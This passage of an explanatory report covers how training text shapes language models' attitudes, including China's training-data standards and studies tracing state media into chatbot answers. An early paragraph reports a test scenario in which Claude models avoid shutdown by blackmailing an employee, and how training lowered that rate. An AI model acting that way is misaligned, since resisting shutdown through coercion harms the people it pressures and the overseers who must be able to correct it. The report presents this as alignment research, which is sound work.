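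On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less than the smaller models had. In more realistic conversations, the aligned and misaligned examples mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the unchanged one. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that examples of either kind may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that later training can teach good behavior more efficiently, which would fit the results with 4chan text.

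Anthropic had more success. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude models on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. They tested the models in a fictional situation where a model can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an employee over an affair. The best mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate comparison, the benefits of training on documents about the principles lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. Anthropic has used these methods, along with others, in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

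The success of the stories suggests that experiments on small models can also underestimate the effect of added text. Tice and colleagues thought their own models might be too small to apply the lesson of a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

Later training may explain much of the difference between the two companies' results. Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's was about other things. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested later training that pushes against the documents, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which a model assigns trading voyages to crews, and trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules, regardless of price.

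They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored the lowest price over the charter, this fell to 13 percent. A small number of contrary examples in post-training could therefore undo most of the effect of adding a large body of approved text.

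Yet in conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so their answers did not reveal that one of them had mostly stopped following it. Multiple-choice tests of political attitudes could mislead in the same way, because they record which view a model endorses when asked but not how it summarizes the news or which facts it leaves out. The added documents also worked less well for rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, the documents raised compliance with those two from 19 to only 53 percent.

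Tice and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch with and without the text in question, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this with a large model. The two companies' experiments measure what a concentrated dose of documents does to a model that has already learned from the web. It would take a far more expensive experiment to find out how much of a frontier model's attitude toward any subject comes from the ordinary pages in its corpus, and how much of that remains after months of post-training. That experiment would also have to cover different subjects, because these tests were about how an AI should behave and about toxic language. Researchers who continued a model's pretraining on Chinese state news came closer to the political case, but they also started from an existing model.

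## What governments ask of training data, and the size of approved corpora

A government can try to control chatbots by regulating the text they learn from, the answers they give, or both. China regulates both. Its rules let developers train on most of the web, including foreign pages, as long as they filter the text and test the finished model. Official bodies have also assembled approved text for developers, but far too little to train a frontier model without other text.

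### China's interim measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

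Under Article 4, services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that, for example, incites separatism, calls for the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Article 7, which covers training data, mostly requires providers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information and take steps to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The political requirements therefore apply mainly to the service and its answers. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model with measures such as further training, and report the output to the authorities.

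Providers whose services could shape public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Inspectors can ask them where their training data came from and how they labeled it.

### Limits on unlawful text

The exact figures come from technical standards. An October 2023 draft from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, would have blacklisted any source with more than 5 percent illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. TC260 published the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on February 29, and it became the basis of a national standard with the same name.

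That national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers training data, models and services. The agency's companion standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers only training data. The government issued both on April 25, 2025, and they took effect on November 1. Their "GB/T" prefix marks them as recommended rather than mandatory, but providers have good reason to follow the service standard because it is meant to support the filing and assessment of public services. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

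| What the provider or assessor checks | Size of the check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% unlawful or "unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
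| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

"Illegal and unhealthy information" covers 29 types of risk. Eight are violations of socialist values, a category that includes subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial offenses and the rights of individuals. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft of the data standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes in its introduction that the draft's idea of safety includes "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

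Once a source has passed, the provider must filter all of its data with tools such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values, and the provider must update it weekly.

These thresholds still allow a lot of forbidden text. Two percent of a 30-trillion-token corpus is 600 billion tokens. A sample of 4,000 items would also usually miss rare material. If one document in 100,000 described a forbidden event, the sample would contain none of these documents 96 percent of the time, although a web collection the size of K2-Horizon's (7.75 billion documents) would hold 77,500 of them. Software that checked a tenth of the collection might find thousands, but the collection would still pass because they make up only 0.001 percent of it.

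The 5 percent rule applies to each source, which may be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. A website devoted to the Tiananmen massacre would fail, but a foreign newspaper or an economics blog with some articles critical of China could pass, because most of its pages are about other things. On this reading, developers can keep most of the surrounding material that Cowen asked about. A strict assessor could still fail such sources, since the 29 risks include copyright infringement, which is common on the web. A lenient one could count a whole open dataset as a single source, so the sites in it would not be tested individually.

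The data standard also requires each type of data, such as text in one language, to come from several sources that each supply at least 1 percent of it. "Source" can hardly mean a single website, because at most 100 sources can each supply 1 percent, and web corpora draw on far more sites than that.

Both standards allow foreign training data, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Providers must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch, but neither standard sets a figure. The service standard also requires providers to find more varied sources in every language they use. These rules suggest that the authorities do not want models to learn only from approved Chinese text.

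### Tests of the finished model

Assessors test answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, the 29 above plus two more: inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. They must update the bank at least once a month. The 90 percent threshold applies to what the model itself writes, before any other program processes it. A provider therefore cannot pass by filtering an uncontrolled model's output, and has to change the model through its corpus or post-training.

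A model should refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or plainly meant to draw out illegal content. It must answer all others, including those about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

These limits make it risky to remove whole subjects from a corpus. A model trained on nothing about modern Chinese politics could hardly answer questions about the political system well. It might also refuse too often, as did a model that Rathi and Radford trained without medical documents and then taught to refuse health questions. A model is more likely to pass the Chinese tests if it has learned the permitted history, gives an acceptable account of it and recognizes the few questions it should decline. Developers can teach these distinctions more directly in post-training than by deleting web pages.

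A high pass rate may partly reflect training on similar questions. The service standard suggests that providers write a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. A model trained this way could do well on questions like those in the bank and still give forbidden answers to unusual ones. In their introduction to the English translation of the standard, CSET's editors doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

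### Approved datasets

The standards mainly tell developers what to take out. Zheng and Yang (2026) argue in *人工智能就绪的公共语料库* ("AI-ready public corpora") that models absorb a worldview and values from their training text, and that existing standards mostly filter out negative content and do little to build up text that serves the public good. They also note that China's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for faster construction of AI corpora.

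The best-known approved dataset is the Chinese Basic AI Corpus, announced on December 20, 2023. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes it as 100 million items that conform to government policy, which developers can download after registering. The items average only 500 tokens each. The Decoder attributes the corpus to a committee of the Cyberspace Administration, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*, the committee belongs to the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body that the Administration supervises.

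Even this dataset is too large for anyone to have read closely. At the rate used earlier for English, 50 billion tokens would take 1,250 full-time readers a year to read. "Approved" therefore probably means that officials accepted the sources and the filtering method, and perhaps read a sample.

Later, larger collections exist, but their political status varies. The software directory ToolNavs, in *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data*, lists a second version of the basic corpus with about 120 gigabytes of text in 38 million items. The same association and the national internet emergency center offer it on a platform with 27 datasets totaling about 2.7 terabytes. State media supply text too. Wikipedia's *People's Daily* describes the Communist Party's newspaper as a supplier of training data that Party leaders consider permissible.

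The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, publishes a separate series of filtered web corpora. The first, *CCI Data* (2023), has 104 gigabytes of Chinese text from 2001 to 2023, which BAAI filtered with keywords and a quality classifier. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* describes a successor with 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22 terabytes of English ones. Nothing in either description suggests that an authority approved the contents on political grounds.

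All but the first of the token counts in the table are rough estimates, based on three bytes per Chinese character and four bytes per English token. According to Zhejiang Daily (2026), a Chinese provincial newspaper, a token represents between half a character and two characters, depending on the model.

| Collection | Size | Tokens | Share of a 30-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Basic AI Corpus | 100 million items | 50 billion | 0.17% |
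| Second version of the basic corpus | 120 GB | 20–80 billion | 0.07–0.3% |
| First BAAI corpus | 104 GB | 17–70 billion | 0.06–0.2% |
| CCI4.0, Chinese pages | 5.2 TB | 0.9–3.5 trillion | 3–12% |
| CCI4.0, English pages | 22 TB | 5.5 trillion | 18% |

The two versions of the basic corpus have the clearest political approval, but each would supply less than 1 percent of the text for such a run. Collections of explicit values are even smaller. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compiles 257,609 rules expressing Chinese values, and people reviewed only about 36,000 of them. The rules are meant for aligning and evaluating finished models, not for pretraining.

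### The model based on Xi Jinping's thought

In 2024 a research institute under China's Cyberspace Administration built a chatbot around official doctrine. According to The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*, which draws on a *South China Morning Post* report, the model covers Xi Jinping's political philosophy and internet-related subjects in line with the government's position. It can answer questions, write reports and translate between Chinese and English. At the time of the report, only the institute's staff could use it.

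The institute credited the "professionalism and authority of the corpus" for the quality of the answers. The Decoder describes that corpus as a curated knowledge base, which could mean documents the model searches or text used to further train an existing model. This description does not show that the institute pretrained a model only on approved text.

Size alone makes that unlikely. Suppose the institute had 10 million tokens of Xi's speeches and commentary on them. By the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this would suit a model with half a million parameters, which could not write or translate a useful report. The actual model almost certainly learned its general language skills from a much larger body of text.

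### What 50 billion tokens could train

The basic corpus is about one six-hundredth the size of a 30-trillion-token training run. It is less than 1 percent of the size of the web text in K2-Horizon's corpus, which is roughly 7 trillion tokens, so the gap is large even without counting code, mathematics and most synthetic text.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 50 billion tokens would suit a model with 2.5 billion parameters. A larger model would do better, but only up to a point. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss after one pass over 50 billion tokens stays above

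1.82 + 2,085/(5 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.366</sup> ≈ 2.07

however many parameters the model has. A model with 18 billion parameters reaches the same loss with 360 billion fresh tokens, about a hundredth of what the largest open models use.

Training on the same text more than once would help. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the largest useful model for a billion unique tokens had 297 million parameters and trained for 5.6 epochs. At the same ratio of parameters to tokens, the largest useful model for 50 billion tokens would have almost 15 billion parameters. But the ratio fell between the two corpus sizes they tested, and if it kept falling at that rate, the limit would be about 8.5 billion. Both figures extrapolate a fit to a corpus 50 times larger than those used to make it, and stronger weight decay could raise the limit.

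Training on the corpus for five and a half epochs would be as useful as training on 190 to 245 billion fresh tokens, depending on which estimate of R\* is right. Repeating the corpus without limit would be as useful as at most 270 billion fresh tokens by the lower estimate and 800 billion by the higher one. The Decoder compares the dataset with the 2 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 2, a good open model from 2023, the year the dataset appeared. Even the higher limit is less than half of that amount.

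TypewriterLM, the historical model trained on 54 billion tokens, gives some idea of the result. It did worse on school science than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller web-trained model. Modern Chinese text has fewer transcription errors and covers modern science, so it would probably produce a better model. But Comma, which had nine times as many unique tokens, was still far behind Qwen3 8B.

An authority could enlarge the corpus with code and mathematics. It could also use a model to generate synthetic text from the corpus, though that model would have learned from unapproved text.

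### Approved text as an addition

A small approved corpus is much more useful as an addition to a large one than on its own. A developer who adds the 50 billion tokens to a 30-trillion-token corpus keeps all the knowledge in the larger corpus and barely changes the cost of training. Repeating them four times would raise their share to about 0.7 percent, close to the 1 percent of synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used to change their models' choices.

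The developer could also save the approved text for late in training. When Tice and colleagues added only half a billion tokens near the end, the effect after post-training was nearly the same. If 1 percent of the basic corpus dealt with a disputed subject, that would be half a billion tokens.

Suppose the rest of the corpus contains 300 million tokens about a disputed event, and 20 percent of them support the official account. Adding 500 million tokens that support it would raise the official account's share to 70 percent. According to the voting formula of Mohri and colleagues, the model would become much more likely to repeat that account. To reach 70 percent by filtering alone, the developer would have to find and remove 89 percent of the contrary text, whereas adding text does not require finding any of it.

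This example may overstate the effect of a general collection of approved pages. Tice and colleagues added documents about the exact behavior they wanted to change, whereas ordinary articles that censors found acceptable may contain little about the subjects an authority cares most about. The contrary pages would also remain in the corpus, so a user might still get the model to repeat what they say.

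### What Chinese developers do

Chinese developers appear to combine large amounts of domestic and foreign text, filter it, and then adjust and test the resulting model. English makes up about four fifths of CCI4.0's web text by size. JoyAI-LLM Flash, whose developers filtered out sensitive content, was also trained on both Chinese and English text. So far, Chinese developers have been able to use foreign text and still produce models that regulators will accept.

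Data suppliers also filter text before developers receive it. Zhejiang Daily reports that a data company in Hangzhou prepared 56 million items for teaching English. It took material from textbooks, books and journals, and removed expressions that were wrong, vulgar or against the rules. A group in Guangzhou built a Cantonese corpus of just over 100 million characters, along with a list of 6,669 safety terms, 30,000 further variants and more than 200,000 test questions. The national standard calls for only 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions. The corpus is tiny, and the safety terms and test questions may well be more valuable than the text.

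Much official investment in corpora has little to do with politics. Hangzhou offers subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for corpora that combine text with other media, and the city's first 50 planned datasets cover fields such as medicine, manufacturing and robotics. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a scientific corpus called Aocang. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) reports that developers are adding it to several commercial models, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. It supplements the much larger body of text they already have, which is also how an approved political corpus would be most useful.

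How often the resulting models refuse or distort answers about politics is a matter for audits. The rules show only what officials ask for.

### Elon Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

A company can also decide to revise its training text without a government asking. On June 21, 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the revised text. He complained that models learned from too much uncorrected "garbage" and asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training.

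The computation would be feasible. Reading and rewriting 30 trillion tokens with a model that has 50 billion active parameters takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is two thirds of the computation needed to train such a model on the same amount of text, and about 1 percent of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest pretraining runs. K2-Horizon's developers have already used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

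Accuracy is a harder problem. The model doing the rewriting learned from the text it is supposed to correct, so it may keep common errors and delete true statements that are rare. It cannot reliably add missing information without new sources, and nobody could read the whole finished corpus to check it. Rewriting documents one at a time may also produce contradictory accounts, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected had happened with their altered biology papers.

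xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 18 days after Musk's post, which was too soon to rewrite a corpus and pretrain a large model on it. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. It is the most visible result of the idea, but an encyclopedia is a very small part of a training corpus. Meanwhile xAI could change Grok's political answers within hours by editing its system prompt, as it apparently did that July.

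### US rules on ideological neutrality

The US federal government has taken a narrower approach than China. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies, when they buy language models, to choose ones that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", vendors should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

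The order sets no limit on unwanted text in a corpus and does not create an approved dataset. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing material such as the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. The order discourages agencies from demanding parameters or other sensitive technical details. Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 also calls mainly for documentation. A vendor could therefore meet the requirements using only post-training and the system prompt.

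Somebody still has to decide which answers are neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that distorts answers, which is a political judgment. If a model breaks the rules, an agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the model out of service. Maintaining a separate model for the government would be expensive for most vendors, so they may adjust the one they sell to everyone.

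## Tracing state media from the web into models' answers

China's rules on training data apply to services for the public in mainland China, but its state media articles are on the open web, where developers everywhere collect training text. A government could therefore influence foreign models without any power over the companies that build them.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that looked for this influence. Five concern China and follow state media from web pages into training data and then into models' answers. The sixth covers 37 other countries. The researchers had to combine several kinds of indirect evidence because outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the state media and compare the two versions.

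They started from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that follow scripts from the central government. Software had picked these out of about 10 million articles in an earlier project, so some were probably misclassified. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

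### Matching five words at a time

The researchers first searched for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has 189.5 million documents. A web page rarely contains only a copied article, since it also has menus, advertisements and other stories, so the researchers looked for shared passages. Their software divides each document into words and lists every run of five consecutive words. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two documents. If neither document contains the same run twice, this is

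similarity = s / √(m n)

where m and n are the numbers of runs in the two documents and s is the number they share. The result is 0 for documents with no runs in common and 1 for identical ones.

The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two 404-word articles have 400 runs each, so they match if they share an 84-word passage, which contains 80 runs. A page that includes a full copy of one of these articles matches it only if the page has no more than about 10,000 words.

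Two people can also write the same five words independently, especially in official prose. To check for such coincidences, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86 percent and the other in 95 percent. Both saw signs of copying more often at higher similarities.

In all, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was higher for political subjects, ranging from about 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword, and was highest for pages about plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages that mention soccer or the weather matched about as often as the average page. Of the five web datasets that make up CulturaX, mC4 has the highest rate, at 2.1 percent, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*,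 a page on the researchers' website.

Waight and colleagues found about 12 times as many copies of state media as of Wikipedia articles when they searched for both with the same method, though the two collections were similar in size. They also report that the state media matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia.

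Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The sites with the most matches include the state news agency Xinhua and the central government's site, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, often in only part of a page. Their list of 3,383 news sites probably missed some, so the true share may be higher. But a developer who blocked every site they identified would leave about 88 percent of the matched documents in the corpus.

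The method looks only for shared wording, so a critical article that quotes a long passage from a Party communiqué would count as a match. This may partly explain the high rate for plenums. But the method misses paraphrases, and the two collections contain only some of China's state media. Match rates were higher when the researchers used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost ten years of transcripts from the main state television news. CulturaX is only one corpus, and commercial developers could have filtered out more of this text or collected more of it.

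### Completing official phrases

Since commercial developers do not publish their corpora, the researchers next tested what finished models had memorized. They used a statistical procedure to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 typical of the other text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's ending with the real one. A phrase counted as memorized if they could turn one ending into the other by changing, adding or deleting fewer than 40 percent of the characters.

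The models had memorized between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, which was at least as high as the share for the general phrases. With a stricter limit of 20 percent, the rates were about half as high.

Official slogans are repetitive, so a model might guess the ending of one it had never seen. To test this, the researchers checked how the openings continue in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one continuation for 44 percent of the general openings, compared with 6 percent of the state openings. Many of the general phrases are boilerplate, such as notices that reposting an article does not mean agreeing with it. The general phrases should be easier to complete than the state phrases, so predictability is unlikely to explain the result.

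The models could also complete some three-sentence passages that the researchers chose at random from scripted articles. This suggests that developers trained the models on whole articles, not only on pages that repeat a slogan.

The rates do not show how much state media is in a commercial corpus, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorized. A model that can recite a slogan may still criticize the government when asked for an opinion.

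### More pretraining on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news matched to it by year, length and broad subject, and a third on general Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated text removed. They then gave all the copies the same brief post-training, mostly in English.

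GPT-4o compared the further-trained models' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had only the post-training. A model trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the more favorable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the examples totaled at most 3.3 million tokens, fewer than two for every million in Llama 2's original training. As with backdoors, a small amount of text was enough to change the model's answers, but here it came near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence.

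All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The table summarizes the answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", after 64,000 examples.

| Additional training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
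| Other state-controlled news | No, a hybrid that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, a socialist democracy |

Other answers fit this pattern less well. The copy trained on general web pages called China's local elections fair and wrongly described a multiparty system, while the copy trained on other state-controlled news mentioned that candidates need government approval. Some favorable answers may therefore come from a small model's inaccuracy about China, whatever text it trained on.

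The difference between scripted news and other state-controlled news is the most useful result, because training on Chinese text or on news alone cannot explain it. But the subjects of the two kinds of news matched only roughly, in categories as broad as local politics.

Scripted news also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. The results were similar with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so post-training in the same language may remove some of what a model picks up from state media.

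One of the journal's referees objected that commercial developers do not train on an almost uniform block of state text. In a real corpus, such text is a small part of the Chinese material and is mixed with neutral and critical writing. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, but reply that state text is a fairly large share of the Chinese text available on the most sensitive subjects, as they had found in CulturaX. The 80 percent figure measures only how often the answers became more favorable, so the change in each answer could be small.

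### The same question in Chinese and English

The effect on Llama was strongest in Chinese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should also be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, 70 of them about China and 191 about other subjects. Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics then chose the more favorable answer in each pair. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language and the assistants would not know which was originally Chinese.

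For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. For the other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, but the results varied by question. The Chinese answers were clearly more favorable on some of these questions and clearly less favorable on others.

The researchers then used language models as judges to compare four commercial models on 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. Correcting for the judges' errors with human ratings changed the results little.

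The Chinese answers showed no clear preference for the British or American government, but several models were more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Chinese state media often covers the Russian and North Korean governments sympathetically, so it may have influenced these answers too.

Questions written by researchers can be artificial, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" In the fifth study, the group therefore used 822 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mention Xi or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favorable in Chinese.

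The group also estimates that 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a message about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such messages, 29 asked for information or an opinion, and 46 asked the chatbot to write something, often for school or work. Any slant in the model's answers could therefore end up in essays and reports whose readers do not know that a model wrote them. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access, so they may not be typical.

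### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the difference between answers in Chinese and English, other countries with controlled media should show a similar difference. The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. This rules out languages such as Spanish and Arabic, which are spoken in many countries with different media. They asked the same four models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

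In the countries with the least press freedom (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Vietnam), the models tended to be more favorable to the government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries (Lithuania, Estonia and four Nordic countries), the answers were about equally favorable in both languages or slightly more favorable in English.

To check whether a model might simply write more politely in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. Favorability toward these two countries was generally unrelated to press freedom where the language is spoken, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China. The main result also held with other measures of press freedom and censorship, and almost always when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.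 It was weaker for questions about individual leaders, partly because the Claude models avoid judging politicians.

This is a correlation across 37 countries, with only six in the least free group. Those six also differ from Nordic countries in wealth, how much people write online and how much of that writing developers collect. Hindi is an imperfect stand-in for Indian media, much of which publishes in English and other Indian languages.

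### Results for newer models

The models in the original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have repeated the memorization test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the study of 37 countries using models that were new when the paper appeared. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on their website, lists ten of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers let these models give longer answers than the older ones, so the memorization rates are not strictly comparable.

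When answering in Chinese, the newer models tend to favor China even more than the older ones did. DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favors China in both Chinese and English, and its English answers use official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". But its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so these answers, like the refusals common in Chinese models, may come from deliberate post-training as well as from the corpus.

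On the political science site Good Authority, the researchers describe a new audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the model's answers in that country's language favor those in power. OpenAI's changes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.5 did not remove this pattern.

### Other reasons for the pattern

Results from newer models do not show what causes the pattern. People may write more favorably about their own country in their own language even without state pressure, and a model would learn this too. The study of 37 countries is evidence against patriotism as the full explanation, because the models do not favor Denmark in Danish or Finland in Finnish the way they favor less free countries in those countries' languages. People may be more patriotic where the press is less free, but censorship and fear of punishment would also make public writing look more patriotic.

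The general web pages in the Llama experiment made the model somewhat more favorable to the government even though they contained no recognizable state text. Some of this effect could reflect ordinary opinion, but Chinese websites are also censored, so no collection of Chinese web text shows what people in China would write if they were free to criticize the government.

Post-training could also differ between languages. Developers probably have more examples and better raters in English than in Turkmen or Tajik, so answers in those languages may stay closer to the attitudes in the corpus. This is compatible with an influence from state media, which post-training would then be masking in English. Developers may also adapt a model's tone to what they expect users in a country to accept, which would produce the same differences without any state media in the corpus.

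All these comparisons are also relative, because the researchers did not compare the answers with an agreed neutral account. English text about China has its own slant, so if a Chinese answer is more favorable than an English one, the Chinese answer may be too generous, the English one too harsh, or both.

Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains all of them together. The evidence is strongest that state-coordinated text is in training data and can change a model's answers. It is weaker on how much that text accounts for the differences between commercial models' answers in different languages.

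### When the influence should be strongest

The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes much of the text on a subject, expresses the key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

China easily meets the first two conditions. Scripts and standard slogans give models many copies of the same wording, which makes that wording easier to memorize. China only partly meets the third. About 71 percent of the world's Chinese speakers live on the mainland, but Chinese is much more common in training data than most languages. By these conditions, the government of Turkmenistan could have a larger effect on answers in Turkmen with far less text. A government that publishes in English has to compete with a huge amount of writing from elsewhere.

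The researchers tested the role of language on a subject without propaganda, the ages at which countries recommend childhood vaccines. They asked three models about 1,128 vaccine doses in 59 countries, in each country's main language. The models gave the American schedule most often, in 65 to 78 percent of cases where the comparison was possible. In countries whose schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o's chance of giving the local answer rose with the share of the language's speakers who live there, from an estimated 8 percent at a share of 60 percent to about 17 percent at a share of 98 percent.

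Health ministries presumably did not publish these schedules to influence chatbots, but an institution can affect a model just by being the main source on a subject in its language. The low percentages also show that even when such a source exists, models' answers often reflect the much larger supply of American text instead.

### Publishing freely and removing criticism

A state that controls its media can change the available text by adding its own account and removing others. Suppose that 1,000 web pages in a country's language discuss an event and 200 of them support the official account. If the state publishes another 200 and has 400 critical pages deleted, the official share rises from 20 to 50 percent. In the voting formula of Mohri and colleagues, the model's answers would shift accordingly if the pages counted equally. The state could do this without choosing any developer's corpus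 or knowing which developers had copied the pages.

Two of the authors, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had studied the effect of removing text before ChatGPT existed. *Censorship of online encyclopedias* (2021) compared Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts in which they appear, and many language programs of the time relied on them. The two sets of embeddings differed in how they associated adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom, and with people and events in Chinese history. Blocking Wikipedia also keeps many potential contributors away, which may be one reason its pages make up only 0.04 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

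Independent news organizations often make their text harder to collect. They need income from readers, so many put articles behind paywalls, and some have sued AI companies for using their work. State outlets have less need to charge and want as many readers as possible. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that most major established news sites block the crawlers of leading AI companies, which do not pay them for access. It adds that this is also why chatbots with web search often send users to state media. Free articles can therefore influence answers through search results as well as training.

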